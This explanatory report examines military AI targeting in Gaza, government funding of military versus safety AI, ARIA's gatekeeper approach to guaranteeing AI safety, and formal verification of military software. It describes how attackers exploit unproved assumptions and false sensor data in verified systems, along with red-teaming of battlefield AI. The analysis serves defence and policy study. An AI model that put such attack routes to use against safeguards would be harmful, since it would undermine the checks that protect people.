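Accounts of the training also differ. The Lieber Institute describes supervised learning, in which developers give the software labelled examples. The computer scientist Rainer Rehak describes "positive-unlabeled learning" in *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system*, a 2026 interview with the German site netzpolitik.org. In this method, developers label some confirmed militants, leave everyone else unlabelled and measure how closely each person resembles the confirmed cases. If Rehak is right, the training data contained no confirmed civilians, so the developers could not have used it to count directly how many civilians the software flagged. Fortune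 (2024) relays a claim that the training examples included civil defence workers. If so, the software may have learned under either method to treat rescue workers' habits as signs of militancy.

### The Israeli military's account

In a public explanation first issued in June 2024, the Israel Defense Forces (IDF, 2024) said it was "completely false" that AI systems select targets autonomously or that the army uses the tools for strikes that violate international law.

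The IDF describes Habsora as a tool that combines separate datasets and suggests physical objects for an analyst to research. It says the analyst must examine the basis of each suggestion independently, consulting further sources where relevant, and an authorised intelligence officer must approve the result. The IDF calls Lavender a "general-purpose database" that organises existing intelligence about operatives of armed groups. It says that staff regularly update the database and verify its data, and that a person's presence in it is not enough to make him a target. In an earlier statement, given to the Guardian in April 2024, the IDF said that it used no AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether someone is a terrorist.

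Under IDF procedures, a person is a lawful target only if they belong to an organised armed group or directly participate in hostilities. An operational commander, not the analyst who identified the target, decides whether to strike. Each strike requires its own assessment of expected military advantage and civilian harm, and the procedures forbid approving strikes by category.

The IDF also argues that the tools make war less harmful. It says that Hamas has tens of thousands of fighters and hides among civilians, so analysts face more intelligence than they can cross-reference by hand. Better access to that intelligence, it argues, should mean fewer errors. The IDF told the Washington Post, in a report republished by the NZ Herald, that the tools had "minimised collateral damage". The Israeli academics Tal Mimran and Gal Dahan regard Lavender and the Gospel as only a very preliminary part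 of targeting, according to Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024).

Both accounts describe a person approving each target. Abraham's officers contradict the IDF on whether Lavender predicts membership, and on whether officers in late 2023 followed the required procedures. One of +972 Magazine's sources, for example, described a directive called "Collateral Damage 5", which authorised strikes on any target if five civilians or fewer were expected to die, and this sounds very much like approval by category. The evidence on both sides is limited, because written procedures don't show whether officers followed them under pressure, and the testimony of a handful of anonymous officers doesn't establish what the whole army did. The IDF's explanation does not include the figures that would help most, which are the error rate, the typical review time and the number of people in the database.

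### How an accurate classifier produces a mostly wrong list

Software that classifies most people correctly can still produce a list made up mostly of non-combatants. Suppose that 1,000 of the 100,000 people in a district are combatants, and that a classifier flags 95 per cent of them but also wrongly flags 5 per cent of the other 99,000. It flags 950 combatants and 4,950 other people, so only 16 per cent of the 5,900 people on the list are combatants. Most of the flags are wrong because non-combatants outnumber combatants by 99 to 1.

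The result depends heavily on the share of combatants, known as the base rate, and on the threshold. The whole example is invented, including the error rates for the two changed thresholds below.

| Version of the example | Combatants flagged | Others flagged | Combatants as a share of the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 950 | 4,950 | 16% |
| Only 100 combatants in the district | 95 | 4,995 | 2% |
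| 10,000 combatants in the district | 9,500 | 4,500 | 68% |
| Higher threshold: catches 70%, wrongly flags 0.5% | 700 | 495 | 59% |
| Lower threshold: catches 99%, wrongly flags 15% | 990 | 14,850 | 6% |

Whether a list that is 16 per cent right is useful depends on how the names are checked. If analysts investigate every name properly, they have 94,100 fewer people to investigate and miss only 50 combatants. This scenario best supports the IDF's description of its tools as a way to direct research. If officers check only that each person is a man, the list remains mostly wrong. For example, if all the combatants are men and half of the people wrongly flagged are women, the check leaves 3,425 people, of whom 28 per cent are combatants.

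Lavender's reported 10 per cent error rate presumably means that about one in ten of the 37,000 names on its list was wrong, or 3,700 people. It cannot mean that the system flagged a tenth of all civilians, because Gaza had more than two million people. But if 3,700 names were wrong, 33,300 were right, and +972 Magazine reported that Israel estimated Hamas's membership in Gaza at about 30,000. Islamic Jihad's members could make up the difference, but only if Lavender had found nearly every member of both groups, which would be remarkable. Perhaps the people who checked the sample defined membership loosely, or perhaps the error rate and the size of the list come from different dates or thresholds.

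Rehak says that on days when the army had struck all its initial targets and still had aircraft ready, it lowered the threshold until it had enough new ones. If so, an error rate measured on an early list is a poor guide to the accuracy of later additions. In the example, lowering the threshold from the higher level back to the original one adds 4,705 people, of whom only 250, or 5 per cent, are combatants. This is less visible in the overall error rate, which averages the new names with the more reliable ones already on the list.

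### Evidence since the first reports

According to TRT World, a Turkish state broadcaster, the Washington Post found that soldiers used facial recognition to compare photographs of people in their homes with the Lavender database. The Post also described software that helped decide whether to bomb 50 buildings in northern Gaza. The software compared the number of active phones with the area's estimated population, and the bombing could go ahead if the result was below 25 per cent. Soldiers said the count missed phones that were switched off and children who had none. Human Rights Watch (2024) had already concluded that four Israeli tools, including one that tracked evacuations by phone, relied on faulty data and inexact approximations.

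In June 2026 Rehak and Taylor Kate Woodcock, a researcher in international law, published a paper concluding that the use of Lavender systematically violated that law. They relied largely on Abraham and the Associated Press for the facts, so the paper adds more legal analysis than independent confirmation. In the interview, Woodcock cited the arms maker Elbit Systems for 850,000 real-time detections in Gaza and Lebanon by the end of 2025. A camera system produces such detections and may detect the same vehicle repeatedly, so the figure is not a count of Lavender's suspects. It does not support her inference that Israel may have targeted about half of the population and infrastructure, or more.

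The most recent testimony is in *NAZA*, a documentary by Abraham and Rachel Szor that opened in Venice in September 2026 and features 24 anonymous Israeli insiders. One of them says that Lavender flagged up to 70,000 phone numbers and made mistakes, according to UA.News' *NAZA Premieres in Venice Featuring Testimony From Israeli Military Personnel*. The count of phone numbers does not replace the figure of 37,000 people, since one person may have several numbers.

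The IDF answered that nobody could verify the witnesses' identities and that only humans select and approve strikes, according to The Times of Israel's *IDF rejects testimonies in Israeli-made documentary about AI-powered killing in Gaza*. Another article in the newspaper, *NAZA’s claims about IDF conduct in Gaza are grave*, argues that the 24 witnesses mostly discuss different subjects and so do not corroborate one another, and that the directors never asked the IDF to respond before release. Abraham told Israeli television that Guardian editors had access to the raw material and that the team had verified the witnesses' identities and the cases they discussed, according to The Times of Israel.

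The film adds witnesses, but the same journalist led the reporting. There is still no independent audit of the 10 per cent error rate. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* accepts that machine learning could in theory make analysts much more accurate, but finds no indication that anyone corrected the model while it was in use. Israel has since used the tools in southern Lebanon, according to the Arab Reform Initiative's *Data, Decisions, and Death*.

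### Bulk data about a state's own residents

Any government with enough records can score its own residents in much the same way. The authorities in the Chinese region of Xinjiang use a system called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) reports that it draws on databases from outside law enforcement, including one of second-hand cars. A car sale reveals little about most people by itself, but it reveals more when combined with a travel record and a list of contacts.

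US agencies can buy much of this kind of data. Suppose one broker sells phone location records under code numbers instead of names, and another sells names with home addresses. A phone that spends every night at one address probably belongs to someone who lives there. Software can use this to match the two files, then add purchases and social media posts. The result may show which named people visit a particular clinic, mosque or political meeting. The agency may have bought each file lawfully, and no single broker sold that list. An analyst could always have done this for one suspect, but AI removes most of the labour of doing it for a whole population. If each person took an analyst an hour, a million people would keep 500 analysts busy for a year.

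The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people against unreasonable searches. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) the Supreme Court held that the police generally need a warrant to obtain a week or more of someone's location history from a phone company. The Court did not rule on data that the government buys. In January 2021 the Defense Intelligence Agency told Senator Ron Wyden's office that it did not read the decision as requiring a warrant for commercial data. The agency added that it kept the locations of phones in the United States in a separate database, and that its staff had received permission to search it five times in two and a half years.

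The Brennan Center, which campaigns for civil liberties, objects in *The Military's Use of AI, Explained* (2026) that the military buys Americans' personal data without any judge's oversight and that the intelligence agencies' internal rules do not meaningfully restrict this. The paper lists data brokers among the sources for the Maven Smart System. The centre wants Congress to pass the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would stop agencies from buying certain sensitive data without legal process. The issue drew wide attention in early 2026, when Anthropic asked the Pentagon to rule out using Claude to analyse personal data bought in this way.

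Much of the disagreement is about when surveillance begins. The agency argues that a database its staff have searched five times is hardly mass surveillance, and that the seller would supply the same data to a private company. Critics say surveillance begins when the government can reconstruct anyone's life at will, because internal rules can change and the people in the database will not know. The critics have the stronger argument when AI examines nearly everyone's records to decide whom to investigate. Dangerous people are also a much smaller share of the population than in a war zone. If the classifier from the earlier example searched 340 million residents for 1,000 dangerous people, it would flag 950 of them along with about 17 million others.

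### Microsoft's decision of 2025

Suppliers can set their own limits. On 6 August 2025 the Guardian, working with +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that an Israeli intelligence unit (Unit 8200, according to Tech Digest) was using Microsoft's Azure cloud service to store recordings of phone calls from mass surveillance of civilians in Gaza and the West Bank. Microsoft (2025) said on 15 August that its standard terms prohibited this use, and hired the law firm Covington & Burling to conduct a review.

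On 25 September, Microsoft's president announced in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* (Smith, 2025) that the company had found evidence supporting "elements" of the Guardian's report, including evidence about the Israeli defence ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft therefore disabled specified ministry subscriptions, including some cloud storage and AI services, but continued its cybersecurity work for Israel. An Associated Press story carried by SecurityWeek reported a firmer finding from the review than Smith did, that Microsoft's products were helping to carry out mass surveillance.

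Microsoft's privacy rules kept its reviewers from opening the ministry's files. They examined the company's own accounts, internal documents and messages, so they could see how much storage the ministry used but not what was stored. Smith acknowledged that the Guardian's sources had information that Microsoft could not access. In his statement, he did not say whether the recordings helped to select targets, and he did not mention deleting them. A unit that had kept copies could continue the work with another supplier.

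## Which governments fund both military AI and safe AI?

Britain, the United States and China all fund both military AI and work to make AI safe. The published figures are hard to compare because some are contracts, some are budget requests and one is an outside estimate.

| Country | Military AI | Safe AI |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Ministry of Defence: £240.6m contract with Palantir, April 2026 to March 2029; more than £1bn for a Digital Targeting Web, due in 2027 | ARIA: £59m for Safeguarded AI, 2024 to 2027. AI Security Institute: an extra £120m, announced in October 2026 |
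| United States | Department of Defense: $2.3bn requested for Maven and the Joint Fires Network in 2027 | Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation: up to $10m for its predecessor in 2024 |
| China | People's Liberation Army: more than $1.6bn a year on AI, estimated from contracts of 2020 | National standards committee: safety framework of 2024, revised in 2025; budget unknown |

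### Britain's attempt at guaranteed safety

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds research that may well fail. Its founders modelled it on DARPA, but defence is not among its legal purposes, which are economic growth, scientific innovation and quality of life, according to an MP quoted by Amin and Wichers in *Dominic Cummings’ "moonshot" agency awarded £52m to US tech firms*. In April 2024 ARIA put £59 million into its Safeguarded AI programme and compared the guarantees it hoped for with the safety standards of nuclear power and passenger aviation, as The Next Web reported in *‘British DARPA’ to build AI gatekeepers for ‘quantitative safety guarantees’* (2024).

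In *Safeguarded AI*, Dalrymple (2024), the programme's first director, points out that we can learn little from a model's good answers about how it would handle questions nobody asked. He wanted a limit, p, on the probability that the system does something unsafe, and the limit had to hold for every starting condition in a given family. In one of his examples, p is 1 in 10,000, and "unsafe" means harming someone who would have been unharmed if the AI had done nothing.

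His method relied on what he called a gatekeeper. For an electricity grid, engineers working with AI would first write a mathematical model of how the grid responds to demand, weather and faults. They would then specify what must not happen, such as a blackout above a certain probability. One AI system would learn to control the grid, and another would search for a proof that the controller stays within the limit. A small, formally verified program would check the proof, and the operator would install the controller only if the proof passed. The checker would reject a faulty proof, so nobody would have to trust the AI that found it. People would still have to trust the model of the grid, because the proof wouldn't cover ice storms, for example, if the engineers had left them out.

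Dalrymple proposed demonstrations in civilian areas such as supply chains, clinical trials and mobile networks. His example specification could not work for a weapon, because a missile that works as intended harms people who would otherwise have been unharmed. An army would have to specify whom the missile may harm, so it would still face the problem of defining a combatant or a launcher for a computer.

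He also hoped to change how rival powers behave. Using a simplified game-theoretic model, he argued that they could agree to use superhuman AI only with such guarantees, provided that the guaranteed systems delivered more than 5 per cent of the economic value of unrestricted AI and that making the world safe against rogue AI took less than 15 years. By April 2025 ARIA had chosen nine British research teams to prepare applications, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025).

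### ARIA's change of course

According to its funding page, *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA had planned to give a non-profit £18 million to develop the machine learning for the gatekeeper. It cancelled this part of the programme shortly before applications closed. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview published by ARIA, Dalrymple explained that the last four or five frontier models had all been more capable than he expected. He thought that many of the abilities he had meant to fund would probably arrive anyway, and that he would more likely than not pick no winner. When ARIA's technology chief asked why they didn't just stop, he quickly agreed to do so.

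ARIA later dropped the next round of grid and supply-chain applications too. Its main programme page, also called *Safeguarded AI*, gives a more worrying reason. The plan had assumed that developers might keep high-risk AI off the open market, so that people could reach it only through safer channels, but the speed of progress had proved this wrong. A gatekeeper on one model does not protect against people who can use an equally powerful model without one.

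Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the start, took over as director, and Dalrymple became an adviser. In a second thesis in May 2026, also titled *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann moved the £18 million into software tools for writing and checking proofs. She also judged that an international consensus on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme had therefore stopped trying to change how rival powers deploy AI, and now aims to help society withstand whatever they deploy, which is much closer to how a defence ministry thinks.

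ARIA is focusing first on cybersecurity, and its call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), offered £20 million for three to six teams and one group of independent attackers. The agency has since backed eight projects with £22 million. In each cycle set out in the call, a team spends six weeks building a piece of software and proving its security properties, the attackers have a week to break it, and the team spends the eighth week studying the results and choosing a harder target. The projects range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices.

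There is reason to expect progress because AI has become good at finding proofs. ARIA cites a benchmark in which existing language models had to write a program from a specification and prove that the program met it. They succeeded on 82 per cent of tasks in Dafny, a language designed for verification, but on only 27 per cent in Lean, a language that mathematicians also use. Somebody must also write the specification, and because it may omit a real route of attack, ARIA funds attackers as well as proofs.

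Ammann's long list of possible uses includes aircraft flight dynamics and airspace management but nothing military. But her best evidence that the approach works comes from a military programme, DARPA's work on hack-resistant vehicles. ARIA's tools will be open source or permissively licensed by default, so both the Ministry of Defence and the Chinese army could use them without asking permission.

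Ammann also hopes that proofs will let AI work in places where a person now has to supervise every step. This may be an improvement for an electricity grid, but in a targeting system it would remove the person whose approval governments cite as the main safeguard.

### The AI Security Institute and the Ministry of Defence

Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The government said the new name reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications, such as the use of AI to develop chemical weapons or carry out cyberattacks, and that the institute would not concentrate on bias or freedom of speech. It also said the institute would work with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, part of the Ministry of Defence. The institute tests the most powerful models before release, and ministers promised it another £120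 million in October 2026, as The Straits Times reported in *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

The institute also runs the Alignment Project, which funds research on making AI act as people intend. The fund totals £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, and covers 60 projects in eight countries, according to *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, from DSIT, the technology department. Computer Weekly's *UK AI alignment project gets OpenAI and Microsoft boost* lists ARIA among the other backers.

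Meanwhile, in September 2025, the Ministry of Defence agreed to develop AI tools with Palantir for intelligence, decision support and targeting. According to the UK government's *New strategic partnership to unlock billions and boost military AI and innovation*, some of these would speed up the "kill chain", a common military name for the targeting cycle. They would form part of the Digital Targeting Web, a plan from the June 2025 defence review to connect sensors, commanders and weapons. The government promised more than £1 billion for the web and aims to have it working in 2027.

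Palantir's military work for Britain could be worth up to £750 million over five years, though press reports often misstate the size of the deal. heise online's *Palantir*, for instance, describes a military partnership of up to £1.5 billion, which is the sum Palantir said it might invest in Britain. The Ministry of Defence has so far signed one contract since the announcement, which it awarded without a competition. The ministry's *MOD Palantir Enterprise Agreement* (2026) gives the contract's value as £240.6 million over three years and its purpose as data analysis for decisions up to and including "live operational decision making".

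The contract notice also lists how the ministry will judge Palantir every three months. The ministry will check whether the platform is available, how quickly the company responds to problems, whether it meets each programme's requirements on time, and whether it keeps its promises on matters such as jobs and modern slavery. The programme requirements may cover accuracy, but accuracy has no indicator of its own, so a platform could meet the availability indicator while consistently making wrong recommendations.

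Whether Britain spends far more on military AI than on safety depends on which programmes are compared. The Palantir contract costs about £80 million a year, while Safeguarded AI costs about £17 million a year, averaged over the three and a half years from mid-2024 to the end of 2027. Including the institute's new funding narrows that gap, but including the Digital Targeting Web makes it much wider. Some military projects are small. In December 2026 the firm Arondite won £3.1 million to help the ministry run AI in frontline conditions, according to LBC's *British AI firms handed first contracts in £180m government scheme*. ARIA budgeted about the same amount for each of its cybersecurity teams.

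The larger weakness is that the safety bodies, including the institute in the technology department, have no authority over what the armed forces buy. The armed forces can learn about the institute's findings through its link with the defence laboratory, but its tests mostly check whether a general-purpose model could help an attacker. A targeting officer needs different information, such as how often a particular system is wrong about vehicles in bad weather.

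Arondite's software is meant to let the ministry swap one supplier's model for another without replacing the underlying systems. That reduces dependence on any one firm, but each swap changes the system, so earlier assurance no longer fully applies. The institute already tests new models and could supply some of the evidence needed to assure the changed system. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, has spoken for both the institute's new funding and the Arondite contract, so he is well placed to ask for that evidence.

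Britain funds both military AI and safe AI without contradicting itself. Verified software would make a targeting network harder to hack, and the government has never promised not to build such a network. But its safety spending is weak evidence that its targeting software is safe, because the two programmes cover different systems.

### The June order and the American testers

The United States promotes both military AI and safe AI in the same document. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued on 5 June, President Trump ordered the national security agencies to speed up their use of AI. The memorandum has four "pillars": adoption, adaptation, assurance and accountability. Under adoption, agencies are to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff "without delay". Under assurance, they must ensure that the AI they adopt is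 reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and must test it rigorously.

The definition of robustness is stricter than one might expect. It includes maintaining a level of performance outside the conditions a system was designed for, and testers can't easily list every such condition. Few image-recognition models would meet the definition if officials took it literally.

The assurance pillar is also meant to give the government control over suppliers. No company may be able to disable a system that the forces depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. Commanders have good reason to want this, since software that stops working during a battle can get soldiers killed. But a supplier that discovers a dangerous fault can't correct it without that approval. Agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the policy, though they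 may grant waivers of up to a year.

The order replaced a memorandum that President Biden issued in October 2024. *National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024), an entry in the AI policy database AGORA, summarises that memorandum as giving priority to safety, security and talent. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) interprets the change as a shift in priority from governance to speed. The privacy group EPIC, in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), accuses the administration of paying "lip service" to constitutional rights. Both criticisms have some merit, but the order does require more testing. It gave the director of the National Security Agency and the director of national intelligence 120 days, until 3 October, to submit standard methods for testing national security AI.

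These officials have the advantage of access to classified systems that a civilian laboratory might never be allowed to examine. But their own agencies also use the technology, and they have to publish the methods only "where appropriate". The timing is also awkward, because the Department of Defense had already announced in May agreements with eight AI companies to put their products on its classified networks, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026).

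The federal centre that evaluates frontier models has no role in Trump's order. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, within the Commerce Department, and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. Biden's memorandum had made the institute the government's main contact for companies that volunteered their models for testing. Trump's order is not addressed to the commerce secretary and gives the department no task. In the same week, however, he signed a separate executive order setting up a framework to vet the most advanced models for national security risks, as FOX 29 reported in *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*.

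The centre's findings can still reach the armed forces. In November 2024 its predecessor set up a task force with the Department of Defense and other agencies to study what frontier models could do in areas such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. As in Britain, this research mainly covers what a model might help an enemy do, and it does not give the centre the power to block a targeting system that mislabels lorries.

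The White House accord of 29 September 2026 has even less to do with military use. Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it, and the Associated Press described it as a promise by the companies to "self-police". The companies voluntarily agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. An auditor might usefully find a fault in a model that the Pentagon also uses, but the accord doesn't oblige the Pentagon to stop using it.

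The 2027 request for Maven and the Joint Fires Network is 230 times the $10 million that Congress made available for the safety institute in 2024. This ratio exaggerates the neglect of safety, because the defence budget also pays for testing and for DARPA's verification research. But a civilian evaluator with a budget that small could not check every model on the Pentagon's networks by itself, even if the law allowed it to.

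Of the three countries, the United States has the policy that comes closest to contradicting itself. Trump ordered both rapid adoption and rigorous testing without saying which takes priority when testing takes too long. Other evidence, including the Pentagon's 30-day target for fielding new commercial models, suggests that speed usually will. heise online, citing GovCon Wire, reports that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, described aiming for 80 per cent success at first, then letting soldiers try the system and report how badly it performed. This is a sensible way to improve a supply forecast, but for software that recommends targets, it matters a great deal whether soldiers try it on a training range or at war.

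### China's commitments and its army's purchases

China's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 called on all countries, especially major powers, to be prudent and responsible in developing and using military AI. A Chinese national standards committee published a framework for AI safety in September 2024 and revised it a year later, but the framework is written for civilian developers and users. China's 2023 rules on generative AI apply to services offered to the public, so they do not cover a system that the army builds for its own staff.

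Much of what outsiders know about China's military AI comes from purchasing records. In *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), Ryan Fedasiuk and colleagues at CSET examined 343 AI contracts from 2020 and estimated that the Chinese army spent more than $1.6 billion a year on AI. A later CSET study, *China's Military AI Wish List* (2026), looked at thousands of the army's requests for proposals from 2023 and 2024, including some for decision-support systems.

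Such records can understate or overstate what the army gets. They omit secret purchases, so the army may be buying more than researchers can count. A request also shows only what an officer wanted, and the supplier may have delivered something much worse, or nothing at all. The $1.6 billion is an estimate from contracts that are now six years old, and there is no comparable figure for safety research, so nobody can say how unequal the spending is.

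The purchases do not clearly break China's promises, because the army can buy many decision-support systems and still say that humans are in control. The call for prudence is too vague to settle the matter, since it sets no error rate, test or minimum review time. In *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), Sam Bresnick of CSET reviewed dozens of articles by Chinese military writers and found doubts about whether the technology could be trusted in war. It is unknown whether those doubts have ever delayed a purchase.

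### Do safety and strength serve one another?

Western officials say that funding military AI does not conflict with funding safe AI. The UK government presents its safety research as a way of "removing barriers to adoption", and Narayan has called trust one of the biggest barriers. He applied the same thinking to the armed forces in the Cabinet Office's *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs*, saying he wants them to adopt AI "ethically, responsibly and rapidly". The White House promises American forces AI that they can rely on "when it matters most", and says AI can make operations precise enough to minimise harm to civilians.

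They are largely right about reliability. An army and its critics both want a detector that reliably finds launchers and a drone that an enemy can't take over. Better testing might have kept the early Maven software from reaching the special forces in Somalia, who disconnected it.

The argument is much weaker where safety means restraint. An army might highly value software that found every junior fighter's home without error, but that reliability would not make the families in those homes any safer. Their safety depends on whether a commander may bomb the house at all, and none of the research these governments fund on proofs or model testing can determine that.

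Trust is also a poor substitute for evidence. If ministers fund safety research because it speeds adoption, they are likely to see a test that clears a system as a success and one that delays a system for six months as another barrier, even though the second test may have been more useful.

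## What can formal verification prove about a military system?

In 2013 a team of professional hackers working for DARPA broke into the Unmanned Little Bird, a Boeing helicopter that can fly itself, and could have crashed it or sent it wherever they chose. In February 2017 a Little Bird took off from Mesa, Arizona, and was attacked in flight by rogue software in its camera and a virus from a USB stick. The attack compromised some subsystems, but the helicopter flew its route safely and the safety pilot never touched the controls. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, by Klein, Andronick and colleagues, attributes the difference to software with machine-checked proofs.

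DARPA paid for that software through High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS), its programme on hack-resistant vehicles. HACMS is probably the best evidence that proofs can protect a military machine. But the helicopter's camera shows how a machine with excellent proofs could still attack the wrong place.

### What HACMS proved

The helicopter's new software ran on seL4, a microkernel. A microkernel is the small core of an operating system that runs with full privileges and controls which memory each program may use and which programs may exchange messages. The designers of seL4 specified how the kernel should behave and proved that its 10,000 lines of C code always follow that specification. They also proved that no program can change data or gain powers beyond what the system's access rules allow. The correctness proof is about 480,000 lines long. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury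 and Richards, 2017) puts the effort at two person-years to design and write the kernel, eleven to prove it correct, and another nine to improve the proof tools.

No one could afford that for all the software on a helicopter. Boeing's engineers instead used the kernel to divide the software into compartments, so that a failure in one couldn't spread. They first ran the old mission software unchanged in a single compartment, which added no security. Then they split it into several compartments with narrow channels between them, and rewrote the most important parts, such as communications and encryption, in a language that rules out common memory errors. The camera software stayed on ordinary Linux, which nobody had proved correct. This method suits armed forces because they own many aircraft whose software they can't afford to replace completely.

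The attack team tested the vehicles at the start of the programme and after each of its three phases. The researchers used a small quadcopter as the open test vehicle, then applied what they had learned to the helicopter.

| Test | What the attackers had | What they achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Start: original quadcopter | Six weeks with the vehicle, its documents and its source code | Took control in flight and crashed the operator's computer |
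| Phase 1: rebuilt quadcopter | Six weeks with documents and source code, wireless attacks only | Failed to break in |
| Phase 2: quadcopter and helicopter | Six weeks with full knowledge of the system, plus administrator control of the camera's compartment | Could wreck the camera software, but could not leave the compartment or disturb the flight |
| Phase 3: helicopter | Malware from a disloyal maintenance worker or inside a camera module | Could not make the helicopter leave its permitted zone |

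The Phase 2 result is the most impressive because the attackers started with access that hackers usually have to gain for themselves. The proof about the kernel explains why they could not get out. Without the proof, their failure would be weak evidence, since another team might have succeeded in a seventh week. DARPA was confident enough in the result to let the team attack the helicopter in flight with test pilots on board.

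Still, the main accounts come from the programme's managers and the kernel's developers, who had an interest in presenting it well. Klein and colleagues also acknowledge that they had no proof of the whole vehicle's security, and that they reasoned informally from the theorems about the kernel to the safety of the system. The networking code, for example, was ordinary C. An attacker who took it over could have altered messages, but could not have forged an authorised command without the encryption keys.

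### What the proof takes for granted

Every proof about software depends on assumptions about the machine that runs it. *What the Proofs Assume* lists those behind the proofs of the seL4 kernel. On one common type of processor, the proofs assume that about 340 lines of hand-written assembly code are correct. They also assume that some 1,200 lines of start-up code have put the kernel into a proper initial state, and that the hardware works as modelled. Some devices can write directly to memory without going through the processor, and the proofs assume that none of them overwrites the kernel. The proof that secrets do not leak covers the kernel's own storage but not timing, so one program might still learn something about another by measuring how long operations take.

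An intelligence service that cannot defeat the proof can attack these assumptions instead, perhaps by tampering with a chip before it reaches the factory. The HACMS designers assumed that the hardware was correct and left radio jamming out of the proof. They proved that the quadcopter would eventually act on any genuine command it received, but a jammer can stop the command from arriving.

CompCert, a compiler with a correctness proof, can still produce errors when an assumption behind the proof is wrong. A compiler translates a programmer's code into instructions for the processor. When researchers tested several compilers with random programs, they found bugs in CompCert only in an unproved part at the front and in its model of the hardware. The central part, which the proof covered, had none of the errors they found there in every other compiler, even after six processor-years of testing.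 This result supports formal verification, but it also suggests that a military with a proved system should spend most of its test budget checking the proof's assumptions.

Aviation Today's *Rockwell Collins-Led Team Demos Ability to Guard Flight Control Software From Attack* (2017) reports that the camera can lock on to a point on the ground and calculate its coordinates, and that the helicopter then circles that point. An attacker who controls the camera's compartment cannot take over the flight computer, but can send false coordinates through the channel that the design allows. Klein and colleagues say this is the worst such an attacker could do, and that the mission software must therefore check what the camera sends. Every theorem about the kernel would still be true if the coordinates were false, but the error might waste an hour on a surveillance flight, and in a strike it could kill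 the wrong people.

A camera can send false information without being hacked. A vision model that mistakes a timber lorry for a missile launcher will send the lorry's coordinates through the usual channel, correctly formatted and encrypted.

### DARPA's programmes in 2025 and 2026

DARPA is now trying to make proofs about conventional software cheap enough for ordinary defence contracts. One large expense is that engineers must rewrite a proof whenever the code or the specification changes, according to ASDNews' *BAE to Aid Secure DoD Software Development* (2024), which reports a $6 million contract for BAE Systems. The contract is part of PROVERS, a 42-month programme to build tools that reduce the work of repairing proofs and that engineers can use without special training. DARPA's *PROVERS* reports that an earlier project showed AI could help to write and maintain proofs. Another team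 in the programme plans to combine seL4 with Rust, a programming language that prevents many memory errors, and use both in an aerospace system, according to SoS-VO's *Industrial Scale Proof Engineering for Critical Trustworthy Applications (INSPECTA)*.

DARPA is also running pilot projects from 2025 to 2028 to collect evidence on costs and benefits over time. Shull reports that the Pentagon assessed one purchase in 2025 and found that formal methods had improved its cost, quality and schedule. His slides give no figures, and officials are still deciding how to measure the benefits, so people who doubt that the methods are worth the price have little evidence to check.

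DARPA has separate programmes for trained models, with less certain goals. One of them, SABER, pays teams to look for weaknesses in battlefield AI by attacking it. This should find faults, but it can't prove that none remain. DARPA (2025) told bidders that SABER focused on models such as those for computer vision and excluded large language models. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reports a $3.9 million SABER contract and notes that the armed forces lack effective ways to assess the vulnerabilities of AI they have already deployed.

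The Artificial Intelligence Quantified (AIQ) programme does seek guarantees, including for generative AI. Its researchers are testing whether mathematics can establish what a model can do and when it will fail. DARPA's *AIQ* notes that rewording a question may change a model's answer. Nobody can yet guarantee that an officer who asks "Which vehicles are launchers?" and then "Are any of these vehicles launchers?" will get consistent answers.

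DARPA invited proposals for the newest programme, CLARA, in February 2026 and expected work to begin that June (DARPA, 2026). CLARA aims to combine machine learning and logical reasoning in one system, so that a person can follow a proof of each conclusion. A rule might be that a vehicle with a raised launch tube is a launcher. The system could prove that its conclusion follows from this rule and the observation of a raised tube. An officer could read the proof and dispute the rule, which is an advantage over a bare score. But the observation would probably still come from a neural network processing pixels, and the proof would not show that it was correct.

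### Proving that a label is stable

Researchers can also prove some things about a neural network directly. The usual property is local robustness. Take an input x, such as a picture, and a small distance ε. The network is robust at x if, for every input x′ within distance ε of x, it gives the same label as for x. In the most common version, distance means the largest change in any single number, such as the brightness of one pixel:

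if |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every i, then label(x′) = label(x).

A network with two inputs is small enough to check by hand. Suppose that a measures how strongly part of an image shows straight edges, and b how much it looks like leaves. The network calculates

score = ReLU(2a − b) − 1,

where ReLU leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. A positive score means "vehicle". At a = 1 and b = 0.5 the score is 1.5 − 1 = 0.5, so the label is "vehicle".

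With ε = 0.1, a can be anywhere from 0.9 to 1.1 and b from 0.4 to 0.6. The score is lowest when a is smallest and b is largest, which gives 1.8 − 0.6 − 1 = 0.2. It is highest when a is largest and b is smallest, which gives 2.2 − 0.4 − 1 = 0.8. Every possible score is positive, so these two calculations prove that the label is the same for the infinitely many inputs in these ranges, which testing inputs one at a time could not do.

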